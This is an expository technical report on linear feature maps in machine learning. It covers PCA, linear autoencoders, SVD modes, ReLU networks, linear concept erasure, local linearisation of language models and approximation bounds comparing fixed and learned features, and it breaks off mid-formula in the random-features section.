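# Linear feature maps: what they let us inspect and what they cannot represent

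## What is a linear feature map, and where can a model be restricted to one?

Most machine-learning models make a prediction in two steps. A function called the feature map turns the input (an image, a sentence, a row of measurements) into a list of numbers called features, and the model then computes an output from that list. A model's performance depends heavily on its feature map, as Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) stress in *Representation Learning*, a review of the field. For that reason, engineers long designed feature maps by hand. A learning algorithm can fit the feature map to data instead, but somebody has to decide which functions the algorithm may choose from.

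A deep neural network places almost no restriction on the feature map. At the other extreme, the designer allows only weighted sums of the inputs, which makes the feature map linear. A weighted sum is easy to inspect because a list of weights describes it completely, but most functions are not weighted sums. Statisticians have faced this trade-off for over a century. It also arises in research on large neural networks, where analysts fit linear maps to the internal values of a network that is not itself linear.

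### Weighted sums, and what they miss

Take a fossil tooth with three measurements in millimetres: length 4, width 2, height 3. The input is $x = (4, 2, 3)$, so there are $d = 3$ inputs. Now define $k = 2$ features:

$$z_1 = \text{length} + \text{width} + \text{height}, \qquad z_2 = -2\,\text{length} + \text{width} + \text{height}.$$

For this tooth, $z = (9, -3)$. The first feature is roughly the tooth's size, and the second is high when the tooth is short for its width and height. In general, a linear feature map with $k$ features of $d$ inputs has the form $z = W^\top x$, where $W$ is a table of weights with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. In this example, the columns are $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1, 1)$. Many models also add a constant to each feature. Mathematicians call such a map affine, but machine-learning researchers mostly still call it linear, and the difference doesn't affect anything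 below.

Each column of $W$ is a direction in the space of inputs. The weighted sums of a set of directions make up a subspace, which is a line or plane through the origin or its higher-dimensional counterpart. The two tooth directions produce a plane. Their sum, $(-1, 2, 2)$, lies in the same plane, so a third feature with those weights would add no information. Its value for the tooth above would be $9 + (-3) = 6$. The rank of a linear map is the dimension of the subspace its directions produce, so the map would still have rank 2 with the third feature.

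A tooth that is 1 mm wider and 1 mm lower, $(4, 3, 2)$, has the same features, $(9, -3)$, so no later computation on $z$ can distinguish the two teeth. The change $(0, 1, -1)$ and all its multiples form the null space of the map, the set of input changes that leave every feature unchanged. The rank plus the dimension of the null space always equals $d$, here $2 + 1 = 3$, so a linear map with fewer features than inputs always has nonzero changes in its null space.

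The readout is the later computation, which turns the features into the output. With the readout $y = 0.5 z_1 + 2 z_2$, the first tooth gets $4.5 - 6 = -1.5$. Substituting the definitions of $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives $y = -3.5\,\text{length} + 2.5\,\text{width} + 2.5\,\text{height}$, so a linear readout on a linear feature map is a single weighted sum of the inputs. A model with a linear feature map can still be nonlinear, because its readout can be nonlinear. For example, the readout could be the product $z_1 z_2$, which is $-27$ for the first tooth and is not a weighted sum of the measurements.

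### Principal components

A person chose the weights above. To learn weights from data, an algorithm needs an objective. Cunningham and Ghahramani's survey *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014) uses a definition that leaves the objective open. A method takes a matrix $X$ of $n$ data points with $d$ numbers each and a target size $r < d$, optimises some objective to produce an $r \times d$ matrix $P$, and returns $Y = PX$ as the new data. ($P$ plays the role of $W^\top$.) Over a dozen classical methods fit this definition. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis picks directions that separate labelled classes. Canonical correlations analysis takes two data sets and picks directions in each so that the resulting features correlate as strongly as possible. Two analysts with different objectives can therefore get quite different weights from the same data, and each set of weights can be correct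 for its objective.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard example. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, start from a search for the one weighted sum of the variables that varies most across the data. If $S$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the variables vary and vary together, then the feature with weight vector $a$ has variance $a^\top S a$. Larger weights would inflate that number without limit, so the search fixes the length of $a$ at 1. The solution satisfies

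$$S a = \lambda a,$$

which makes $a$ an eigenvector of $S$ and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ the variance of the feature. The next component has the greatest variance among weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The directions come out perpendicular to one another. For two variables that each have variance 2 and covariance 1, the first direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with variance 3 and the second is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ with variance 1. The first component thus accounts for 75% of the total.

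PCA also has an older, geometric derivation, which Cunningham and Ghahramani trace to Karl Pearson in 1901. Let $M$ be a matrix whose $r$ columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Multiplying the data $X$ by $M^\top$ compresses each point to $r$ numbers, and multiplying by $M$ maps those numbers back to a point in the original space. PCA chooses the $M$ that minimises the total squared reconstruction error, $\|X - MM^\top X\|^2$. Today $M^\top$ would be called a linear encoder and $M$ a linear decoder.

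Jolliffe and Cadima analyze nine measurements on each of 88 teeth from a deposit of the early mammal *Kuehneotherium*. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance. All its weights have the same sign, so it is a weighted average of all nine measurements and reflects overall size. The second accounts for 16.7%. It has negative weights on the three length measurements and positive weights on the six for height and width, so it reflects an aspect of shape. A two-dimensional plot of these two features therefore keeps over 95% of the variation in the nine-dimensional data.

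The signs of PCA weights are arbitrary, because reversing every weight of a component gives an equally good solution, and different software may do so. The components also depend on units, so recording one variable in centimetres and the rest in millimetres changes the result. Analysts often rescale every variable to the same variance first, which gives different components (for the teeth, the first two then account for 93.7% of the variance). PCA uses no labels, so it keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not they help with a later prediction.

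### What a deep network adds

Stacking linear maps only produces another linear map, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Bengio and colleagues give this as the reason linear features cannot be stacked to form deeper, more abstract ones. A deep network avoids this by applying a simple nonlinear function to each weighted sum, then taking weighted sums of the results, and repeating the process. The list of numbers at any intermediate stage is a hidden state. If the readout is the last layer, everything before it is the feature map.

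Suppose we add a nonlinear step that replaces any negative tooth feature with zero, and call the result the hidden state. The tooth $(4, 2, 3)$ had features $(9, -3)$, so its hidden state is $(9, 0)$. Another tooth, $(2, 3, 4)$, has features $(9, 3)$, which the step leaves unchanged. The average of the two teeth, $(3, 2.5, 3.5)$, has features $(9, 0)$, which also stay unchanged. A linear map would have produced the average of the two hidden states, $(9, 1.5)$. With the nonlinear step, the effect of adding a millimetre of length depends on the tooth, so no single table of weights describes the whole computation.

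The network gains expressiveness, the range of functions that a class of models can represent or closely approximate. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes it as the volume of the space of functions a model can reach, and counts model A as more expressive than model B if A can approximate at least every function that B can. For models of a single input $t$, the functions $at + b$ are a subset of the functions $at^2 + bt + c$, so the second class is more expressive. A model of the first class that outputs 0 at $t = 0$ and 1 at $t = 1$ must output 2 at $t = 2$. If the true value there is 4, no amount of data or training will let the model fit all three points.

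Expressiveness in this sense is a property of a class of models before any training. It does not guarantee that training will find the best function in the class, or that a bigger class will predict better from a small sample. The rule also cannot rank two classes if each contains functions that the other lacks.

### Where the restriction can sit

The strictest option is to make the whole path from input to features linear, as in PCA followed by a classifier. Even a nonlinear readout cannot recover the part of the input that falls in the map's null space. This loss can make predictions less accurate, but it may have no effect if the discarded directions are irrelevant to the task.

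A designer can also restrict one part of a model to a linear map and leave the rest nonlinear. Suppose the decoder is linear and rebuilds teeth as weighted sums of $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1, 1)$, while the encoder can be any function. If the encoder outputs the code $(3, -0.5)$ for the original tooth, $(4, 2, 3)$, the decoder returns $(4, 2.5, 2.5)$. This is as close as the decoder can get, because every tooth it rebuilds has equal width and height. Each number in the code has a fixed and visible effect on the reconstruction, but the linear decoder doesn't make it any easier to see how the encoder arrived at the code.

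Restricting the readout is more common. *Neural Feature Learning in Function Space* (2023) covers the case of a linear layer on top of given features, where every output lies in the subspace of functions that those features span, which limits what the model can express. From the features $t$ and $t^2$, for example, a linear layer can make $3t - 2t^2$ but not $t^3$. How much this restricts the model depends on where the features come from. In an ordinary deep network, the earlier layers train together with the readout and can adapt to it. At the other extreme, random features come from a nonlinear map whose weights are drawn at random and never trained, so only the linear readout is trained.

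The linear part can also be in the middle of a model. *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (2025) places a matrix $A$ between two invertible nonlinear networks, and the null space of $A$ determines which inputs the whole function sends to zero. Such a model cannot send exactly three inputs to zero, because the null space contains either one point or infinitely many. The paper also proves that the architecture can fit any finite training set to arbitrary precision, so a restriction on expressiveness may never show up in the training error.

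A partly linear model still predicts less accurately if its linear part is too weak for the task, and its nonlinear part remains opaque to anyone inspecting it.

An analyst can also leave the deep network unrestricted and fit a linear map to its hidden states to study them. Cognitive neuroscientists do this to test whether a network's activations can account for recorded brain responses. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) points out that the individual weights of such a map are often not interpretable, because nobody can say what each activation represents. The purpose of linearity here is instead to limit how far the analyst may transform one space to match the other. The paper adds that a nonlinear map is just as legitimate if it corresponds to a well-specified hypothesis.

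This arrangement doesn't change the network's accuracy or expressiveness, but the analyst can miss information that the network uses. Suppose an analyst studies the small network above through a map that keeps only the first number of the hidden state. The map gives 9 for both the tooth with hidden state $(9, 0)$ and the tooth with hidden state $(9, 3)$, so the analyst may conclude that the network treats them alike, even though its later layers use the difference. How much an analyst misses in practice depends on whether networks store their features as directions, which is the linear representation hypothesis.

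Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability intrinsic when the designer builds it into the model through structural constraints, and post-hoc when it comes from analysing an existing model. A linear map can provide either kind using the same algebra, though the drawbacks differ.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

So far, this report has used "easy to inspect" without defining it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He argued that people ask for interpretability when predictive accuracy leaves out something they care about. For instance, a firm may want its hiring algorithm to be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but have no formula for lawfulness or ethics. He distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

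Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The tooth map meets this standard because it needs only six multiplications and a few additions. A linear map from 1,000 inputs to 100 features does not, because it needs 100,000 multiplications, though each is trivial. Simulatability therefore depends on size at least as much as on linearity.

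A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the tooth map, the weight $-2$ means that an extra millimetre of length lowers the shape feature by 2. We can interpret the weight this way only because we already know what "length" means. If the inputs were anonymous or heavily engineered, the same weight would have no intuitive explanation.

Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Lipton notes that for linear models, researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. Deep networks had no such guarantee when he wrote. PCA does well by this standard because its components are eigenvectors, which standard software computes directly, and they are unique apart from their signs if no two variances are equal.

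A model can have one of these properties without the others, which is partly why Lipton denies that linear models are always more interpretable than deep ones. For example, training a linear readout on 10,000 random features is ordinary linear regression, which is well understood. But no one can work through the resulting model by hand or interpret its weights, because it has too many features and they have no meaning.

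When an analyst fits a linear map to a trained network, all three properties describe the map rather than the network. A map with two features may be simple enough to check on paper even though the network has billions of parameters and lacks all three properties. Lipton classes this kind of analysis as post-hoc explanation, which he distinguishes from transparency. It sacrifices no predictive performance, but even an analyst who understands the map perfectly still has to show that it reflects what the network does.

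## What does a linear map let an inspector see?

Someone who inspects a model usually wants to know how the output would change if an input changed. For a linear map, the answer doesn't depend on the starting point. Take three inputs, two features and one output:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_2 - x_3, \qquad y = 2z_1 - z_2.$$

Substituting the features into the readout gives $y = 2(x_1 + x_2) - (x_2 - x_3) = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. An inspector can tell from this formula, without running the model, that raising $x_2$ by 1 raises $y$ by 1 for every input. The formula is also easier to read than the separate layers, where raising $x_2$ by 1 raises $y$ by 2 through $z_1$ and lowers it by 1 through $z_2$, and where $x_3$ has a negative weight in $z_2$ even though raising $x_3$ raises $y$.

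A deep network loses this property at its nonlinear steps. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the tooth network above. With a ReLU on both features, the output becomes $y = 2\max(z_1, 0) - \max(z_2, 0)$, and the weights depend on the signs of the features:

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ |
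| positive | negative | $2x_1 + 2x_2$ |
| negative | positive | $-x_2 + x_3$ |
| negative | negative | $0$ |

The network is linear within each of these four regions of its input space, but the weight of $x_2$ is 1, 2, −1 or 0 depending on the region. Each extra unit can be on or off, so $k$ units allow up to $2^k$ regions. Twenty units already allow about a million. (With few inputs, many of the on-off patterns never occur.)

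### Blind spots

A change to the input leaves $z_1$ unchanged only if $x_1$ falls by as much as $x_2$ rises, and it leaves $z_2$ unchanged only if $x_2$ and $x_3$ change by the same amount. Only multiples of $(-1, 1, 1)$ do both. For example, the inputs $(1, 2, 1)$ and $(0, 3, 2)$ have the same features, $(3, 1)$, and the same output, 5. The readout also cancels some changes that do alter the features: the change $(0, 1, -1)$ raises $z_1$ by 1 and $z_2$ by 2, but $y$ stays the same. For larger maps, standard elimination finds the whole null space in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the map's size. An auditor can therefore list in advance every kind of input change that will not affect the model's output.

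Adding the ReLUs keeps the blind spot $(-1, 1, 1)$, because a change in that direction leaves the features the same. It also creates new blind spots that exist only at some inputs. The input $(1, 1, 3)$ has features $(2, -2)$ and hidden state $(2, 0)$. Raising $x_3$ makes $z_2$ more negative and doesn't change the hidden state. Lowering $x_3$ doesn't change it either until $x_3$ drops below 1, where $z_2$ turns positive. At $(1, 2, 1)$, even a tiny change in $x_3$ alters the hidden state, because $z_2$ is already positive.

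Such blind spots are hard to find in general. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even the simplest version of the problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever gives two different inputs the same output, is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem remains NP-complete even if each unit has at most two nonzero weights, as in the example here. This is a worst-case result, and some layers are easy. For instance, a layer with fewer units than inputs always has blind spots.

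### Many layers, one matrix

Stacked linear layers amount to a single linear map, whose matrix is the product of the layers' matrices. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, mention this as one reason researchers often found linear networks uninteresting. It is useful to an inspector, though, because one matrix describes everything the layers do together. Ten square layers with 1,000 units each contain ten million weights, but that matrix has only one million entries.

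Nobody can read a million weights either, but the singular value decomposition (SVD) sorts them. It writes any matrix $M$ as a sum of modes,

$$M = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where each mode measures the input along a direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by a singular value $s_i$, and outputs it along a direction $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For the map from the three inputs to the two features, the SVD gives this complete list:

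| Change in the inputs | Change in $(z_1, z_2)$ | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2, -1)$ | $(3, 3)$ | $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ |
| $(1, 0, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ | $1$ |
| $(-1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $0$ |

Any change to the inputs is a weighted sum of these three, so they account for everything the map does. If most of the singular values of a large matrix are close to zero, the inspector can concentrate on the few modes with larger values.

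The modes also help explain training. Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived how deep linear networks acquire the modes of the function they are learning. As *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) summarises, the network learns the modes in order of their singular values. Each mode follows an S-shaped curve whose time constant is inversely proportional to its singular value, so a mode twice as strong takes about half as long. The modes separate cleanly only if the starting weights are suitable. For two layers, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives the condition that one mode's input direction must not mix with another's output direction.

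Saxe and colleagues also followed a nonlinear network, and its modes behaved similarly, but they had to estimate the mode strengths from the correlations between its inputs and outputs, which summarise only the linear part of its behaviour. An inspector cannot get a full list of modes from the weights of a ReLU network. For two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the output is $W_2 D(x) W_1 x$, where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Because $D(x)$ depends on the input, each region has its own product $W_2 D(x) W_1$, with its own SVD.

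### Knowing the right answer in advance

Inspection is easier if one knows what a model should have learned. An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder that learn together to rebuild the input. A linear autoencoder with a code of $p$ numbers minimises the same squared error as PCA, but its encoder $B$ and decoder $A$ can be any matrices of the right size:

$$E(A, B) = \sum_t \|x_t - ABx_t\|^2.$$

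Baldi and Hornik proved that the best product $AB$ is unique if the covariance matrix of the data is invertible and has no repeated eigenvalues. This product projects each input onto the subspace spanned by the first $p$ principal components, so the error on a new input is its squared distance from that subspace. The theorem determines the subspace but not $A$ and $B$, because the decoder can undo any change of basis in the code.

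This result is stronger than it may seem, because the error is not a convex function of the weights. With one input and one code unit, the error is proportional to $(1 - ab)^2$, which is zero at $a = b = 1$ and at $a = b = -1$ but positive at their midpoint, $a = b = 0$. A non-convex function can have many local minima where training gets stuck, but Baldi and Hornik showed that every local minimum of the error is a global minimum. Every other point where the slope is zero is a saddle point, from which the error falls in at least one direction.

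The full-rank saddle points are projections onto any other set of $p$ principal components, and the remaining error is the variance of the components left out. Nine tooth measurements and a code of two numbers give 36 possible pairs of components, so there is one minimum and 35 such saddles. The minimum loses 4.5% of the variance, while an autoencoder stuck on components 2 and 3 would lose at least 78.8%. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) count the independent directions in which the plane can rotate away from each saddle to reduce the error. There are two from components 2 and 3, since either component can rotate towards component 1. An inspector can therefore diagnose an unfinished training run by checking which components the model has found.

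According to *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017), Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) that every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared error is global, so depth adds no bad local minima. But deeper networks have some saddle points where no direction curves downward, which may make them harder for an algorithm to leave.

Knowing the optimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Baldi and Lu warn in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) that local minima can return if the designer removes some connections between layers. For autoencoders whose decoder is the transpose of the encoder, Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky report in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) that the starting weights can keep training from reaching the PCA solution in some limits of large size. Even when training falls short,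 the inspector can compare the result with the known optimum. Baldi and Hornik wrote that a rigorous extension to nonlinear units "seems more difficult", and the inspector of a trained nonlinear autoencoder usually has no formula for the optimum.

### Proving that a concept is gone

Sometimes the inspector wants to prove that a model cannot use a certain property, such as gender in a hiring model. Linear concept erasure edits the features so that linear classifiers can no longer recover that property. Belrose and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean feature vector.

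A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score on the class mean. If the training loss is convex, the loss on an average prediction is never higher than the average loss, so replacing every data point with its class mean never increases the classifier's expected loss. If all the class means are the same, the classifier gets the same input every time after this replacement, so it cannot do better than a constant guess.

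Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between every feature and every class label, which a closed formula can enforce:

$$r(x) = x - K^{+} P K (x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the data, $K$ rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and $K^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts from $x$ only the part that correlates with the concept. Of all affine edits that meet the condition, this one, called LEACE, changes the data least in mean squared distance.

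Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies represented by BERT, a language model. After they erased gender from the features, logistic regression could predict a person's gender only at chance level, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between the genders in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. It rose again to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited features, so erasing gender linearly did not make the predictions equally good for both genders.

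The guarantee is also narrower than "no linear classifier can find the concept" suggests. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study a hospital that shares numerical summaries of chest X-rays for diagnosing collapsed lungs but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. Suppose that one feature remains after erasure, with these values for eight patients:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
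|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 2, 2, 2 | 4 |
| No collapsed lung | −2 | 0, 0, 0 |

Both columns average 1, so a linear classifier that minimises a convex loss will ignore the feature. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the feature to tell exactly which patients have a tube, because the two groups have different values within each row. Even without the diagnosis, the rule "tube if the value is above 1" is right for six of the eight patients. The guarantee covers expected convex loss, and a classifier can get more patients right without lowering that loss.

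He and colleagues prove that the leak within rows is unavoidable if the diagnosis and the tube are associated. No edit can then preserve a linear signal for the diagnosis and also prevent linear classifiers from detecting the tube both across all patients and within each diagnosis. On real X-rays, they could still detect chest tubes within diagnosis groups after LEACE. They add that the guarantee holds for the data used to compute the edit but may not hold for new data.

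Nonlinear classifiers are a bigger problem because they can separate groups that have the same average. For example, if one group has the values −2 and 2 and the other has −1 and 1, both average 0, but the squares are all 4 in the first group and all 1 in the second. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. In a deep network, the layers after the edit are also nonlinear, so they may still use a concept that no linear classifier can find.

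Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, present a method for blocking nonlinear classifiers and track how much useful information is lost in the process. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) evaluates its method by training classifiers on the edited features, which cannot rule out that a better classifier would recover the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a nonlinear guarantee, but the guarantee requires the edited representation to be independent of the concept, a much stronger condition than equal means. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier and leave the rest of the data intact. In the worst case, the features could contain the concept in encrypted form.

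### Exact weights, one input at a time

A ReLU network has no single set of weights, but it does have exact weights for each input. Golden, Sandler and York (2025), in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, propose to inspect those. If no layer adds a constant, the output is exactly

$$y = J(x)\,x,$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the ReLU version of the three-input example, the input $(1, 2, 1)$ has the weights $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output 5. The input $(1, 1, 3)$ has the weights $(2, 2, 0)$ and the output 4. Both sets of weights are exact in their own region, but applying $(2, 1, 1)$ to $(1, 1, 3)$ would give 6.

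*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extends the idea to language models, which use smoother nonlinear functions. One of them, Swish, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. For an input of 2, the factor is about 0.88 and the output about 1.76. Multiplying the input by the ordinary Jacobian, which is about 1.09 there, would give 2.18. Golden instead freezes the factor at 0.88, which leaves a linear function that reproduces 1.76. He does the same for the other nonlinear parts of the model, including attention, which combines information from different words. For several models with up to 70 billion parameters, the resulting matrices reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision.

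Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller models, needs a matrix for each token (a word or part of a word) in the input, and each matrix has over nine million entries. But Golden found that a few modes of the SVD account for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading input directions matched tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some that had no clear connection to the prompt.

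These weights deserve less trust than the ReLU ones. In a ReLU network, the same weights predict the output for every input in the region, so an inspector can test them on other inputs. Golden's matrices hold only at the input where he computed them, and he notes that they would be extremely different a short distance away. Reproducing one output is a weak test because many sets of weights can pass it. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the output is 5, the weights $(1, 2)$ pass, and so do $(5, 0)$. Which of these weights the method produces depends on which factors are frozen.

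Exact weights can also be uninformative. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, built image classifiers that compute a separate set of weights for each image and then take a weighted sum of its pixels. One version classified the images accurately, but its weights were barely better than chance at locating the relevant object. The network had apparently computed its answer first and then produced weights that gave that answer. Versions whose weights came from a decoder suited to images did much better.

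Golden and colleagues say their method produces a "large collection of linear models", one for each input of interest, so the inspector still has to combine them, most obviously by averaging. On simulated genetic data, the average Jacobian over the test set accurately recovered the separate effect of each gene variant. But averages can hide effects that change sign. A network that computes the absolute value of $x$ has a weight of 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. If the data are balanced between positive and negative inputs, the average is 0, as though $x$ had no effect.

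To recover interactions between two positions in the genome, Golden and colleagues had to average separately over the possible combinations for each pair. A genome with 1,000 positions has 499,500 pairs, and interactions among three or more positions would need further averages.

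## How much representational power does the restriction cost?

A linear map is easy to inspect because it can represent so few functions. It cannot represent even exclusive or (XOR), which has only four data points. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

### Four corners of a square

The four inputs are the corners of a square, and each class consists of two opposite corners. Any affine function $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$ satisfies

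$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b = f(0,1) + f(1,0).$$

To compute XOR, a linear classifier $f$ would need to be negative on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and positive on the other two corners. The sum $f(0,0) + f(1,1)$ would then be negative and $f(0,1) + f(1,0)$ would be positive. But the two sums are equal for any linear $f$, so no choice of weights classifies all four corners correctly. The best linear classifier gets three right. Least-squares regression does worse, because it gives both inputs a weight of zero and predicts 1/2 everywhere.

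Adding the product $x_1 x_2$ as a feature lets a linear readout compute XOR, since XOR equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. But the designer has to know that the task needs this product. Parity extends XOR to more bits, and is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a chosen subset are 1. With 20 input bits there are $2^{20}$ subsets, and a linear readout needs a fixed set of over a million features to be able to compute parity on any of them.

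The alternative is to keep the feature linear and make the readout nonlinear. The sum $z = x_1 + x_2$ is 1 when XOR is true and 0 or 2 when it is false, so a readout that checks whether $z = 1$ computes XOR. The same method works for the parity of any subset of bits, with the sum of those bits as the feature and a readout that checks whether the sum is odd. A linear feature map therefore fails on XOR only if the readout is also linear.

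### Points on a circle

For a similar example in compression, suppose the data are spread evenly around the unit circle. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2, so every direction has variance 1/2 and the best single linear feature keeps half of the total variance. The angle $\theta$ is also a single number, but it determines the point exactly, as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$.

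Making only the encoder or only the decoder nonlinear doesn't help here. With a linear decoder, all reconstructions lie on one line, which leaves an average squared error of at least 1/2. With a linear encoder that keeps the horizontal coordinate, a point and its mirror image below the axis get the same code. The best reconstruction is the midpoint between them, and the error is again 1/2. The angle is also an imperfect code, because it jumps from 360° to 0° between neighbouring points. Any continuous one-number code gives some pair of opposite points the same value.

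Eckart and Young published the general rule for linear compression in 1936. If a matrix $X$ has singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, then the smallest squared error of any rank-$k$ approximation is

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}\hat X \le k} \|X - \hat X\|^2 = \sum_{i > k} s_i^2,$$

and keeping the first $k$ modes of the SVD achieves it. As with linear autoencoders, the average error per point for centred data is the variance of the omitted components. If 100 components have equal variance, 10 features keep 10% of it. If each component has half the variance of the one before, 10 features lose less than 0.1%. The rule applies to maps as well as data. The map from three inputs to two features in the previous section had singular values $\sqrt{3}$ and 1, so its best rank-1 replacement loses a quarter of its squared size.

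### Fixed features against learned ones

A designer can guess the product that XOR needs. For larger tasks, one can choose a big library of features in advance, such as polynomials or waves, and train only a linear readout. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared this approach with a network that adjusts its features to the task. The network has $n$ units, each of which applies an S-shaped function $\phi$, called a sigmoid, to a weighted sum of the inputs:

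$$f_n(x) = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k\, \phi(a_k \cdot x + b_k).$$

Training can change the directions $a_k$ and the shifts $b_k$ as well as the readout weights $c_k$.

Barron measured the difficulty of a function $f$ by writing it as a sum of waves and adding up their amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency. The total, $C_f$, is large for functions that oscillate strongly. (For the single wave $A\cos(\omega \cdot x)$ it is $A|\omega|$.) If $C_f$ is finite, then for every $n$ there is a network with $n$ units whose mean squared error, over inputs within distance $r$ of the origin, is at most

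$$\frac{(2 r C_f)^2}{n}.$$

The proof expresses $f$ as an average over infinitely many units. A random sample of $n$ of them approximates this average with a squared error that shrinks like $1/n$.

Now suppose the designer has to choose all $n$ features before seeing $f$. For inputs spread evenly over the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, Barron proved that some function with $C_f \le C$ will have a mean squared error of at least

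$$\kappa^2\, \frac{C^2}{d^2}\, n^{-2/d},$$

however well the readout fits. Here $\kappa$ is a constant no smaller than about 0.005, and $C_f$ uses a measure of frequency suited to the cube. The number of inputs $d$ now appears in the exponent, which makes a large difference to how fast each bound falls:

| Inputs $d$ | Growth in $n$ that cuts the network's bound tenfold | Growth in $n$ that cuts the fixed-feature bound tenfold |
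|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 billion |

Fixed features do so badly because there are so many uncorrelated functions of a high-dimensional input. Take the waves $\cos(2\pi k \cdot x)$ where the entries of $k$ are non-negative whole numbers that add up to at most 5. There are 21 of these waves with two inputs and 3,003 with ten, all uncorrelated with one another. Barron showed that $n$ fixed features can't closely approximate all of $2n$ such functions, because on average they account for at most half of each. Any 1,500 fixed features therefore leave half or more of at least one of the 3,003 waves unexplained. A network needs only a few units for any one wave, since it can align their weights with $k$.

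These results compare rates, and the difference may be decisive only for very large models. With ten inputs and the constants in Barron's theorems, the lower bound on error for fixed features exceeds the upper bound for networks only once $n$ passes about a billion. Below that, the theorems don't prove that learned features approximate better.

$C_f$ can also grow exponentially with $d$, and then the network may need exponentially many units. Barron lists many functions for which $C_f$ grows only like $\sqrt{d}$ or $d$, and for comparing two $d$-bit integers it is at most $2\pi d(d+1)$. The majority function, which checks whether at least half of the bits are 1, falls outside the class for which he had such a bound, even though a simple network can compute it. His theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but he noted that no known algorithm was certain to find one in a reasonable time.

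### Random features

With random features, the designer doesn't have to guess which features will be useful, but training can't adjust them. A linear readout can recover almost any function of the inputs from enough random features, so the main question is how many a given function requires.

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, begin with a linear case. The target is a weighted sum of $d$ independent, normally distributed inputs, with a weight vector of length 1. The features are $r$ other weighted sums of the same inputs, with random weights. The readout can match only the part of the target's weight vector that lies in the span of the random ones, which on average has a share $r/d$ of its squared length. A model that learned its features could represent the target with just one, but with at most $d/2$ random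 features, the squared error is almost certain to be at least 1/4 when $d$ is large.

Their main theorem is about a single ReLU neuron, $\max(0,\, w^* \cdot x + b^*)$, whose weight vector has length $d^3$. If a combination of random features $\sum_i u_i f_i(x)$ approximates it with a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then for large $d$

$$r \cdot \max_i |u_i| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{cd}}{200\, d^4},$$

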